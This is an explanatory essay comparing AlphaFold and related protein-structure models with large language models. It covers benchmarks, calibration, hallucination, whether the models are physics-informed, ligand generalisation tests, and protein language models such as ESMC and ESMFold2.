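The first CASP17 results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among the structures they produce. The report gives ranks without accuracy scores, so it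 doesn't show whether any team's antibody predictions have come much closer to the experimental structures.

### What "largely solved" covered

Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, including Moult, apply the phrase to single protein chains. The claim covers the question CASP started with in 1994, which was what shape a protein with a given sequence normally takes.

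This measure of success leaves out much of what biologists want to know. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work. Ten targets in CASP16 had several distinct shapes, and assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one of the five involved an accurate model of a previously unknown shape. For RNA, neural networks did no better than older methods, and both did badly when no similar structure was available. There are far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to train on.

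Results for drugs were mixed. AlphaFold 3 placed drug-like molecules with a median error just over 1 Å and beat every competing group. Specialists usually count anything below 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want 1 Å. About half of the predictions fail by that standard. Groups that tried to rank compounds by how strongly they bind put about 71 of every 100 pairs in the right order, compared with 50 by guessing. Giving the groups the measured structures didn't improve the rankings.

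Cutting a protein short can also change its shape in ways that current models fail to predict. One CASP16 target was a fragment of a viral protein. In the experiment, the fragment's end folded back and joined a sheet, but most models extended it as a helix, which is probably the shape it has in the full-length protein.

Google DeepMind has since dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Randolph asked Moult about this in August 2026, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. Moult was not surprised, because the company had picked a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. But Moult said that a "whole string" of related problems remains open.

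### How researchers test language models

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that predictive models such as AlphaFold generally have a fixed problem and an outside measure of success. LLMs have no such single problem, so their developers use at least four types of test.

The simplest measure of a language model is its perplexity on text that was not in the training data. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. If one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 8, and another splits it into 800 with a perplexity of 12, their total losses are 1,000 × ln 8 = 2,079 and 800 × ln 12 = 1,988. The second model predicts the document better despite its higher perplexity. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how useful a chatbot is after post-training.

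Question sets measure something closer to what users want. MMLU, from 2020, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to chemistry. GPT-3 got 44% right. By 2024 the best models were near 90%, which made it hard to tell them apart by score.

For open-ended requests, researchers often ask people which of two anonymous replies they prefer. Ranking sites turn the votes into ratings, with

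P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. A lead of 100 points means that people prefer model A about 64% of the time. These votes measure what people like, which includes tone and layout as well as accuracy. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, and it came second on a leading site. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

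The fourth type of test gives an agent a whole task and checks the result. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. The agent changes the code to fix each bug, and it succeeds if the software then passes a set of tests.

### Three tests in 2026

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of programming ability for more than a year. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. This made a difference of a few points hard to interpret.

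CASP's targets become training data once they are public, but CASP uses new ones every two years, and laboratories produce them anyway in their own research. Someone has to write new test questions for an LLM, and once those are on the web, they can end up in the next model's training data.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much a model's result depends on the scoring method. Its 544 questions are easy for people, but its creators at Google built them from questions that some model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to be right over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Mistakes in seeing what was in an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The single-try score is the relevant one for someone who asks one question. But an agent may take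 many steps in a row, and if each has an independent 97% chance of success, ten steps all succeed only 74% of the time.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress is so fast that a year-old score can be badly out of date. In the same month, the best models got nearly all of one test right and less than half of another. Both results are informative, but there is no obvious way to average them into a score for how good LLMs are.

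### What could play the part of a crystal structure

A crystal structure gives a position for nearly every atom in a protein, so researchers can score a whole prediction against one measurement. Experimental structures can contain errors. CASP16 predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest improvements to three of them. According to a 2022 comparison of 904 human proteins cited by Nielsen, AlphaFold was usually more accurate than structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that works on proteins in solution. But AlphaFold's predictions and crystal structures describe the same object, and further experiments can settle most disagreements.

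An LLM's success is hard to measure, first because most requests have many good answers. Two excellent summaries of a report can have almost no sentences in common, and a summary that suits a specialist may be useless to a child. Choosing the requests is also difficult, since any question set is only a sample that somebody picked.

Of the ways to check a language model's output, formal proof checking is the closest to comparing a predicted protein with its crystal structure. In a language such as Lean, a program checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. It accepts any valid proof, however unusual, and can check a proof of a theorem that no person has ever proved. In this respect it is better than a crystal structure, which is available only for a protein that somebody has measured. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended,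 and the checker doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting. Software tests are weaker because they try only some of the inputs a program might receive.

How success is measured depends more on the task than on the type of model. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tests LLM-based coding agents on predicting protein structures, so their predictions can be scored against measured structures, as AlphaFold's are. According to a machine-written summary published with the paper, the agents do reasonably well when they can search sequence and structure databases, but much worse without them. They are also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

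### Stated confidence

AlphaFold 2 is much better at judging its own work. Jumper and colleagues compared its confidence score, pLDDT, with true accuracy on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than its training data. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The best-fitting line was

true lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

so chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. The line matters as much as the correlation. If every pLDDT were 20 points too high, the correlation would be exactly the same, but biologists would trust predictions that they shouldn't. Individual chains can still be well off the line, since a correlation of 0.76 accounts for only about 58% of the variation in accuracy.

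Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe a harder test of the same ability. For each of 24 proteins, a program had to pick the best of about 8,040 predicted structures. AlphaFold 2's own scores typically picked a structure only 0.02 lDDT worse than the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best independent methods picked structures about 0.05 worse than the best one.

Confidence scores are less reliable for complexes. The CASP16 group that was best at ranking its own models put the best one first for only about 60% of targets. In Jang and colleagues' tests, AlphaFold 3 produced 25 structures for each antibody complex. On average 43% were acceptable, compared with 52% of those with the highest confidence. For protein pairs in general, choosing by confidence made no difference, with 74% acceptable either way. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov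 and Viliuga, 2026) converts such scores into probabilities that a model will exceed a given DockQ. The method fits a curve to scores and known results, constrained so that a higher score never gives a lower probability.

An LLM is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Pretrained models can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, but post-training can make their calibration worse. The confidence a model states in words can be much less well calibrated. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from January 2025, had to state their confidence in each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 3% right, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was almost 90 percentage points. This exaggerates the problem, because the exam included only questions that GPT-4o and other leading models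 had already got wrong.

A comparison that OpenAI published in September 2025 is more useful. It gave short factual questions to two of its smaller models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first if only correct answers count, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. OpenAI's researchers argue that most question sets encourage guessing because they penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", and suggest deducting points for errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

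AlphaFold 2 has an advantage here because DeepMind could train its confidence estimates against measured structures. Developers can train an LLM in a similar way on questions with known answers, but much of what people ask has no reference answer to check against.

### Hallucination

AlphaFold 3's hallucinations occur in disordered regions of proteins. AlphaFold 2 usually draws these regions as long, loose ribbons, which biologists learned to recognise. AlphaFold 3 can instead give them a compact, plausible structure, because nearly all the experimentally measured structures it trained on are of ordered protein. DeepMind reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold 2's predictions, including the ribbons, to the training data. Abramson and colleagues report that the hallucinated regions usually still have very low confidence scores (pLDDT), so a biologist who checks the scores can catch most hallucinations.

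LLMs can hallucinate as plausibly as AlphaFold. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, complete with case names and quotations, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. As with AlphaFold's errors, part of the cause was that the model had learned what a typical example looks like, and it produced a typical citation when it had no real case to draw on. When the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT generated a false confirmation. Unlike AlphaFold's predictions, the citations came without a confidence score, so the lawyers would have had to look up the cases to discover that they didn't exist.

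Hallucinations can also be harder to identify in predicted protein structures than in text. In CASP16, many models predicted a helix in a flexible loop of a turkey virus protein. They scored badly because the NMR structure had no helix there, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that the loop sometimes does form one and that the experiment missed it. Only another experiment can test this suspicion, whereas a search of court records was enough to show that the lawyers' cases did not exist.

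## Whether AlphaFold is physics-informed

A model could predict a protein's structure by working out how its atoms attract and repel one another, or by recognising similarities to proteins in the training data. CASP scores only the finished structure, so a high score doesn't show which method the model used. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold 2 "incorporates physical and biological knowledge about protein structure", which makes it sound "physics-informed". That term can mean that engineers put a physical equation into the training loss, that they built the geometry of space into the network's design, or that the network learned physical regularities from data.

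### A physical equation in the loss

The term comes from Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*. Their method is for problems where scientists know the governing equation but have few measurements. The network takes in a time and a place and returns a quantity such as the speed of a fluid. Its loss has two parts:

loss = mean of (prediction − known value)² + mean of f²

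Here f is the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. The training program can calculate f at any point, even where nobody has measured anything.

For example, the equation du/dt + u = 0 describes a quantity that decays over time. If the network's current output is u = 1 − t, its slope is −1, so the left side of the equation is f = −1 + (1 − t) = −t. At t = 0.5, the penalty is f² = (−0.5)² = 0.25. The exact solution that starts from 1, u = e^(−t), gives f = 0 everywhere.

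Raissi and colleagues tested the method on Burgers' equation, a simplified equation of fluid flow in which a smooth wave steepens until it is nearly vertical. They gave a network of 3,021 parameters only 100 known values, all from the starting moment or the edges, and checked the equation at 10,000 other points. The network's solution differed from the exact one by about 0.07%. When they checked the equation at only 4,000 points, the error was 27%, so the equation supplied much of the information.

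AlphaFold 2 has no such equation in its loss. Physicists can approximate the forces between atoms, but according to Jumper and colleagues, predicting structures from these forces had been difficult because simulating even a moderate-sized protein takes too much computation, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and accurate models of the forces are hard to produce.

The nearest equivalent is the violation term. Like f, it needs no measured structure for comparison, but it covers only a few rules of local geometry and leaves out electric charge and energy.

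### Geometry in the design

AlphaFold 2 fits the looser meaning, built-in geometry, much better. Jumper and colleagues describe its design as having a "physical and geometric inductive bias". An inductive bias is a feature of a network that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. AlphaFold 2's main parts compare like this:

| Part | What it contributes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
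| Violation term | Plausible bonds, no overlapping atoms | Physical rules in the loss |
| Rigid backbone triangles | Correct bond lengths and angles within each triangle | Chemistry in the design |
| Invariant point attention | The same shape whichever way the protein faces | Symmetry in the design |
| Triangle updates | Distances that fit together in space | Geometry in the design |
| Hydrogen bonds | Weak bonds that hold helices and sheets together | Training data |
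| Links between alignment columns | Clues to which residues touch | Evolution |

The rotational symmetry is real physics, because the forces between atoms don't depend on a protein's orientation. But it is so general that a network could predict a straight line for every protein and still satisfy it perfectly, without containing any information about how proteins fold. The triangle inequality is similarly general, since it holds for any three points, whether they are atoms or cities on a flat map.

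Hydrogen bonds are better evidence that AlphaFold 2 learned something physical. Jumper and colleagues point out that the network's predicted structures have well-formed hydrogen bonds, although no part of its loss scores them directly. Traditional programs usually include a formula that favors them.

### Amber relaxation

AlphaFold 2 does use an explicit model of physical forces, but only after the network has finished. The software passes the predicted structure to Amber, a force field, which is a formula for the energy of a set of atoms. In outline, it is

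E = Σ k(r − r₀)² + angle and twist terms + Σ (A/r¹² − B/r⁶ + C·q₁q₂/r)

The first sum treats each bond as a spring with resting length r₀ and stiffness k. The last sum covers pairs of atoms that aren't bonded. These atoms repel each other strongly when too close and attract each other weakly when slightly farther apart, and their charges q₁ and q₂ add a push or pull.

The software lowers this energy by gradient descent, adjusting the atoms' positions instead of the network's parameters. In Amber, the bond that joins two residues has a resting length of about 1.34 Å and a stiffness of 490 kilocalories per mole per square ångström. If AlphaFold 2 makes this bond 0.2 Å too long, the penalty is 490 × 0.2² = 19.6 kilocalories per mole. That is several times the energy of a typical hydrogen bond, so relaxation shortens the bond.

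Relaxation with the Amber force field starts after the network has determined the fold. It removes broken bonds and clashes, but Jumper and colleagues found that it doesn't improve accuracy on either GDT or lDDT. This makes sense because most of the corrections are small, while the tightest cutoff in the usual version of GDT is 1 Å and the version of lDDT they used considers only one carbon atom per residue.

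AlphaFold 3 has fewer built-in constraints. Besides the residue frames, DeepMind dropped the loss for bond geometry and the special treatment of bonding patterns, according to *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025).

This left more for the network to learn, and co-folding models, which predict several molecules bound together, still make basic chemical mistakes. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) checked predictions from AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. The ligand was too close to the protein in 23.4% of the predictions and had the wrong handedness in 16%. Boltz-1x, a version of one of the models, corrects most of these faults by adding physics-inspired forces during denoising. As with Amber, explicit physics made the structures more plausible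 but not more accurate, since Boltz-1x is no better at putting the ligand in the right place.

### The case for a learned energy function

A protein in a cell tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximation of this energy. They suggest that the network uses the alignment of related sequences to find the right region among all possible shapes, then uses the learned function to find the lowest-energy shape in that region. They use "energy" loosely to mean a score that is best near the protein's true shape, not a quantity that a chemist could measure.

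To test this, they took away the alignment and gave AlphaFold 2 a candidate structure, or decoy, as a template. They hid the decoy's amino acid sequence and removed nearly all its side-chain atoms, so that the network couldn't simply match one sequence with another. They then calculated

score = pLDDT × pTM × TM-score between the decoy and AlphaFold's output

where pTM is the network's own estimate of its TM-score. The last factor lowers the score if AlphaFold 2 abandons the decoy and predicts something else. With values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, for example, the score is 0.68.

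The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. Roney and Ovchinnikov compared the ranking by score with the ranking by true accuracy, where a correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Method | Rank correlation | Mean TM-score of its top choice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network trained to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand | 0.760 | 0.901 |

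AlphaFold 2 also did better than every competing method on decoys from CASP14. The CASP14 structures were newer than AlphaFold 2's training data, so the network couldn't have memorised them.

One objection is that AlphaFold 2 ordinarily relies heavily on the alignment. With neither an alignment nor a template, its predictions for the 133 proteins had a mean TM-score of only 0.408. Roney and Ovchinnikov accept this and argue that judging a shape is much easier than finding it. They linked two copies of AlphaFold 2, one to generate shapes and one to score them, and searched for a shape with a high score. Without any alignments, this improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins. In other cases, the search got stuck on a poor structure.

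Later work on LC8, a protein that binds to many disordered proteins, supports a weaker version of the idea. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold's scores correlate with measured binding strength. It also concludes that the learned energy function probably resembles the natural one only near its minima, the shapes a protein settles into.

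### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two very different folds, for example when they bind a partner. They make a good test because a network that had learned the energies should find both folds. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 such proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. AlphaFold 2's training data probably included both structures of each protein.

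They ran AlphaFold 2 in several ways, along with AlphaFold 3, and generated more than 280,000 structures. Together, the methods found both folds for 32 of the 92 proteins, or 35%. AlphaFold 3 found both for seven. The most successful method, AF-cluster, found both for 18 by giving AlphaFold 2 small groups of related sequences instead of the full alignment. The team then generated about 280,000 more structures for seven proteins whose alternative folds were not in the training data. AlphaFold predicted only one of those folds correctly, and that protein was the closest relative of a fold switcher that was probably in the training data.

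Chakravarty and colleagues also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to 76 of the pairs. It chose the more stable fold 50% of the time, no better than chance. This test is harder than ranking the decoys, because both structures are real and their energies may be close. But AlphaFold 2's ordinary confidence scores also failed at an easier task. Nearly 70% of the highest-confidence AF-cluster structures matched neither experimental fold, compared with about 30% of all AF-cluster structures.

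A bacterial protein called RfaH gives more direct evidence of memorisation. One end of it forms helices in the resting protein and a sheet in the active one. When Chakravarty and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 once with an alignment, it predicted the sheet. After recycling its output twice, it predicted helices instead, although the alignment still pointed to a sheet. That alone doesn't rule out a learned energy function, since the helices are the more stable form in the complete protein. But when the researchers entered only the sequence of that end, without an alignment, AlphaFold 2 predicted helices in all 25 runs. In the laboratory, this fragment forms a sheet on its own, so the prediction matches the structure in the PDB rather than the fragment's actual behaviour.

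*Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2's architecture on the PDB after removing alternative protein shapes. The resulting model, CFold, correctly predicted 57% of the removed shapes, which it could not have memorised. Its successes involved small to moderate changes, such as one domain turning relative to another, and it systematically failed on proteins that switch folds.

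Researchers still disagree about how much AlphaFold 2 infers from alignments. Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, found that AlphaFold 2 could predict both forms of RfaH and of another protein, Mad2, from some small groups of sequences. Scrambling the alignments made correct predictions rarer, which suggests that the links between columns mattered. Lee and Porter gave 12 of the same groups to CFold and generated 1,200 structures, none of which matched an experimental structure. They conclude that AlphaFold 2 can predict a fold from such a group only if the fold was in its training data. But CFold was trained on fewer structures, so it may also be worse at inferring structure from alignments. Porter's laboratory produced both this review and the study of 92 proteins, so the two aren't independent.

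### Ligands in ruined pockets

Co-folding models are very good at placing ligands on ordinary tests. Masters and colleagues cite a benchmark in which AlphaFold 3 placed over 93% of ligands correctly when given the binding site, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a physics-based program. They then tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models would change their predictions when there was no longer any physical reason for a ligand to bind.

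Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that helps to control cell division, with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged side chains in CDK2's pocket hold ATP's negatively charged phosphates. Masters and colleagues changed all 11 residues whose side chains touch the ATP, in three different ways. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound:

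| New residues in the pocket | ATP bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | 61% | ATP in its known position |
| All glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | Much the same position |
| All phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0% | ATP in or near the old pocket |
| Residues of opposite size and polarity | 0% | ATP still in the old pocket |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, since ATP still binds fairly often in the simulation. The other two results are much stronger evidence. In several of those predictions, atoms overlapped because the models placed ATP where the new side chains needed to be.

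Masters and colleagues repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, it placed 78% of the ligands correctly in the original proteins. After the changes, 42% to 52% were still in the same place, depending on the type of change. The damage therefore affected where AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand in some cases, but not in many others.

AlphaFold 3 also responded partially when the researchers changed the ligand instead of the protein. Glucose binds through its hydroxyl groups, which they blocked one at a time with methyl groups. In simulation, unmodified glucose was bound 91% of the time, and glucose with two methyl groups only 6% of the time. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out of the pocket gradually as methyl groups were added, and still left it nearby.

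The alignment may partly explain the failure. After 11 changes, a database search will probably return the same related sequences and templates as before, so most of the network's input stays the same. This also means that the models rely more on a protein's family than on the atoms in its pocket. The comparison is limited because Masters and colleagues checked the altered proteins by simulation, not in a laboratory.

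### Ligand poses unlike the training data

Škrinjar and colleagues used real complexes instead of altered ones. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes of proteins and ligands released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of all four models they compared. For each complex, they looked for the most similar one in the training data:

similarity = share of the pocket that matches × overlap of the two ligands in shape and chemistry

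If 80% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its contacts with the protein were accurate.

All four models, including AlphaFold 3, became less accurate as similarity fell. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for pocket size and for large families of near-identical complexes, which suggests that unfamiliar complexes are not simply harder. The models often found the pocket but placed the ligand wrongly inside it, so finding the pocket was not the main problem.

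More data of the same kind didn't solve this. Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of the PDB, which added over 25,000 entries. This made more of the test complexes familiar, but Boltz-2 did no better on those that remained unfamiliar. The models did somewhat better with ligands that had more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as the building blocks of DNA, even in new pockets. A network trained on one kind of molecule in many different proteins may learn something general about how it binds, but most drug-like molecules appear in only a few proteins.

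In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its own system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, with similarities of 0 to 20. In one of the company's examples, AlphaFold 3 got a ligand wrong in a cryptic pocket, which stays closed until the ligand binds. The company also reports 2.3 times as many high-accuracy predictions as AlphaFold 3 on a set of 334 antibody complexes.

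The company reported these figures for its own product. If they are accurate, poor performance on unfamiliar ligands is not a fixed limit of neural networks. They don't show that IsoDDE has learned more physics, because a system can also improve by training on more varied data or by generating more candidates and choosing better among them.

### What Boltz-2 learned

All these tests use a model's best predictions. Hasyim instead measured how often Boltz-2 would produce each possible shape, including very rare ones, and compared the results with experiments and force fields.

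The best evidence for learned physics came from EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that carries amino acids to the ribosome. Its compact and open forms were both in the training data, but Boltz-2 also produced a half-open form that was not. One force field has an energy minimum at exactly this shape. A second has only a change in the slope of the energy there, so the support is partial.

Boltz-2 was much worse at estimating how common each shape is. Chignolin, an artificial protein of ten residues, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 gave this a chance of 0.0025%. The standard formula for converting populations to energies is

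ΔG = RT · ln(p_folded / p_unfolded)

At room temperature, RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. The experiment gives ln(0.55 / 0.45) × 0.6, or about 0.1, while Boltz-2's figure gives about 6.4, so the model greatly overestimates the folded state's stability. It makes a similar error with EF-Tu bound to GDP, a small molecule that should hold the protein open. Boltz-2 gave the open form a probability of only 0.0009%, although the force field doesn't penalise that form.

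Hasyim also examined three complexes from Runs N' Poses. In the first, the correct pose closely resembled the training data, so Boltz-2 could have found it through either memorisation or generalisation. In the second, the correct pose bore very little resemblance to the training data, but Boltz-2 still found it 74% of the time. In the third, every pose it favoured was at least 20 Å from the right place and looked much more like the training data than the true pose did. Three complexes are too few to estimate how often each case occurs, but they show that the same network can generalise on one problem and produce poses resembling its training data on another.

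### Which version deserves the name

Neither AlphaFold 2 nor AlphaFold 3 is a physics-informed neural network in Raissi and colleagues' sense. AlphaFold 2 is physics-informed if the term includes a design based on spatial geometry and some chemistry, though "geometry-informed" would be more accurate. The term fits AlphaFold 3 less well, because DeepMind removed much of that design and left the network to learn the geometry and chemistry from examples.

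Whether AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 count as physics-informed therefore depends mostly on what they learned. They have learned real regularities about which structures are plausible, and these sometimes extend to shapes they have never seen. But a physical model's prediction should change when someone fills a binding pocket with bulky side chains, and these models' predictions often don't. A chemist can reasonably trust them more for a familiar protein with a familiar type of ligand than for a new combination, which is still sensible to check with a simulation or an experiment.

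The same kind of question arises about whether an LLM has learned about the world its training text describes. An LLM can answer a well-known puzzle correctly by reasoning or by recalling similar text. Researchers try to tell which it did by changing a detail of the puzzle so that the familiar answer becomes wrong.

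## Systems that combine the two

Three kinds of system combine features of AlphaFold and large language models (LLMs). Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as LLMs learn from text. Some researchers train LLMs on protein structures. LLM agents can also run structure-prediction models as tools.

### How filling in blanks reveals contacts

A protein language model learns from amino acid sequences alone, by filling in hidden letters as BERT and AlphaFold 2 do. The loss is again the cross-entropy:

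L = −mean over hidden positions i of ln p(xᵢ | visible letters)

AlphaFold 2 has a whole alignment to draw on, but a protein language model normally gets one sequence at a time.

Suppose a family of proteins has these letters at positions 12 and 40, where K is the positively charged lysine and E the negatively charged glutamic acid:

```
              12         40
protein 1     K    ...   E
protein 2     K    ...   E
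protein 3     E    ...   K
protein 4     E    ...   K
```

If the training program hides position 12, a network that doesn't use position 40 can at best give K and E a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69. A network that uses position 40 can give the correct residue a probability of 1, for a loss of 0. If the pattern held in only 90% of the family, the best possible loss would be 0.33, still much lower than 0.69. Training therefore strengthens the link between the two positions. The network has no spatial information, but such links usually join residues that touch, as they do in an alignment.

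The link shows up in the network's attention, because information from position 40 has to reach position 12. As Yoo explains in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on a 2026 preprint of the same name, researchers can read contacts from the attention weights with a very simple formula:

p(i and j touch) = σ(b + Σ wₕ · aₕ(i, j))

Here aₕ(i, j) is the attention between residues i and j in head h, σ turns any number into a probability, and b and the w's are fitted to known structures. With one head, b = −4 and w = 10, an attention of 0.6 gives a contact probability of 0.88, and an attention of 0.01 gives 0.02.

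The researchers fitted this formula on only 20 examples and tested it on 20,775. Twenty examples are far too few to learn how proteins fold, so most of the information must already be in the language model. In the test, they counted only pairs at least 24 places apart on the chain. For a protein of 200 residues, they took the 200 pairs with the highest probabilities and measured what share of them actually touch.

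A link between two positions doesn't prove contact. If residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also vary together without touching. A list of contacts also contains no atom positions, so a structure model has to supply them.

### ESMFold in 2022

In 2022 a team at Meta built ESMFold, a structure model that uses the team's protein language model, ESM-2, in place of AlphaFold 2's alignment. ESMFold passes ESM-2's output to a simplified version of the Evoformer and then to a structure module like AlphaFold 2's. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* reports that the team trained these later parts on Protein Data Bank (PDB) structures and around 13 million AlphaFold predictions.

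ESMFold needs no database search, so it is 10 to 100 times faster than AlphaFold 2, according to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*. But it is less accurate, as the CASP14 scores in the section on architecture show.

ESMFold's structure-trained part adds information to what ESM-2 provides. For *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), researchers split the internal numbers of ESMFold's folding layers into separate features and had an LLM interpret them. In the pair table, 91% of the features were geometric. The vectors for single residues mostly kept the sequence information they received from ESM-2. Adding the folding layers' features to ESM-2's output improved predictions of how residues relate to one another by up to 0.32 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

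### ESMC and ESMFold2

Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation in California, released successors to both models in May 2026. The language model is ESMC and the structure model is ESMFold2.

ESMC's largest version is a transformer with 6 billion parameters and 80 layers. It learned to fill in hidden amino acids in about 2.8 billion sequences, roughly 56 times as many as ESM-2 learned from. According to Yoo, 156 million came from UniRef, a standard protein database; 621 million from MGnify, a catalogue of genes from environmental samples; and 2 billion from the Joint Genome Institute, an American sequencing centre.

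The extra data made a large difference. ESM-2 had stopped improving much as it grew, while ESMC's contact predictions kept improving up to 6 billion parameters. *ESM Cambrian*, from EvolutionaryScale, the company that first developed ESMC, reports that the 600-million-parameter version rivals an ESM-2 model five times its size.

Biohub's *ESMC 6B* reports a training computation of 2.37 × 10^23 FLOPs, about 80 times the estimate for AlphaFold 2 and about a fortieth of the computation used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The formula C = 6 × N × D implies that the model processed about 6.6 trillion residues in training, or about 2,400 per sequence in the collection. Most proteins are only a few hundred residues long, so ESMC probably went through the data several times.

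ESMFold2 turns ESMC's output into atom positions in four steps:

1. ESMC processes the sequence. The software combines the output of all its layers, using learned weights, into a table of residue pairs.
2. A stack of 48 folding layers refines the pair table. Tamarind Bio's *Use ESMFold2 Online* explains that these layers use triangle multiplication and small feed-forward networks, with no attention.
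3. The network runs the table through the folding layers again, as AlphaFold 2 does in recycling. *Biological Molecules as Language* gives up to six cycles in training and ten in normal use.
4. A diffusion transformer generates the atom positions, as in AlphaFold 3, using the pair table as a guide. Another part of the network estimates the errors.

Biohub froze ESMC's parameters while training ESMFold2, so only the new parts changed. Biohub trained these parts on the PDB and AlphaFold's predicted structures, with a cutoff of September 2021. The model's documentation, *ESMFold2*, lists 0.2 billion parameters without ESMC, so the language model accounts for about 97% of the total.

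ESMFold2 can use an alignment but doesn't need one. A model that learned to depend on alignments can be far less accurate without them. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenDDE, a structure model similar to AlphaFold 3, on 334 single proteins from the FoldBench test set. Its mean TM-score was 0.938 with alignments and 0.438 without. The original ESMFold scored 0.869 on the same proteins without alignments.

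### Antibodies with and without alignments

Alignments give few clues to where an antibody touches its target, so antibodies are a good test of using a language model instead. The table gives the share of antibody–target interfaces in FoldBench that reached an acceptable DockQ score. The first row is from the 2026 preprint, as reported in Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, and the other two are from the independent test by Jang and colleagues described earlier.

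| Test | ESMFold2, no alignment | ESMFold2, alignment | AlphaFold 3, alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub's preprint | 50 ± 2% | 53% | 47 ± 2% |
| Jang and colleagues, average of 25 structures | Not tested | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Jang and colleagues, most confident of 25 | Not tested | 52.4% | 52.4% |

Biohub says ESMFold2 is more successful than AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, even without alignments. The preprint's figures support this only weakly, because the ranges 48–52% and 45–49% overlap. In the independent test, ESMFold2 with alignments was slightly better on average, but the two models tied at 89 of 170 interfaces when only each model's most confident structure was counted. A safer conclusion is that ESMFold2 without alignments is about as good as AlphaFold 3 with them, which is still striking for a method that skips the database search.

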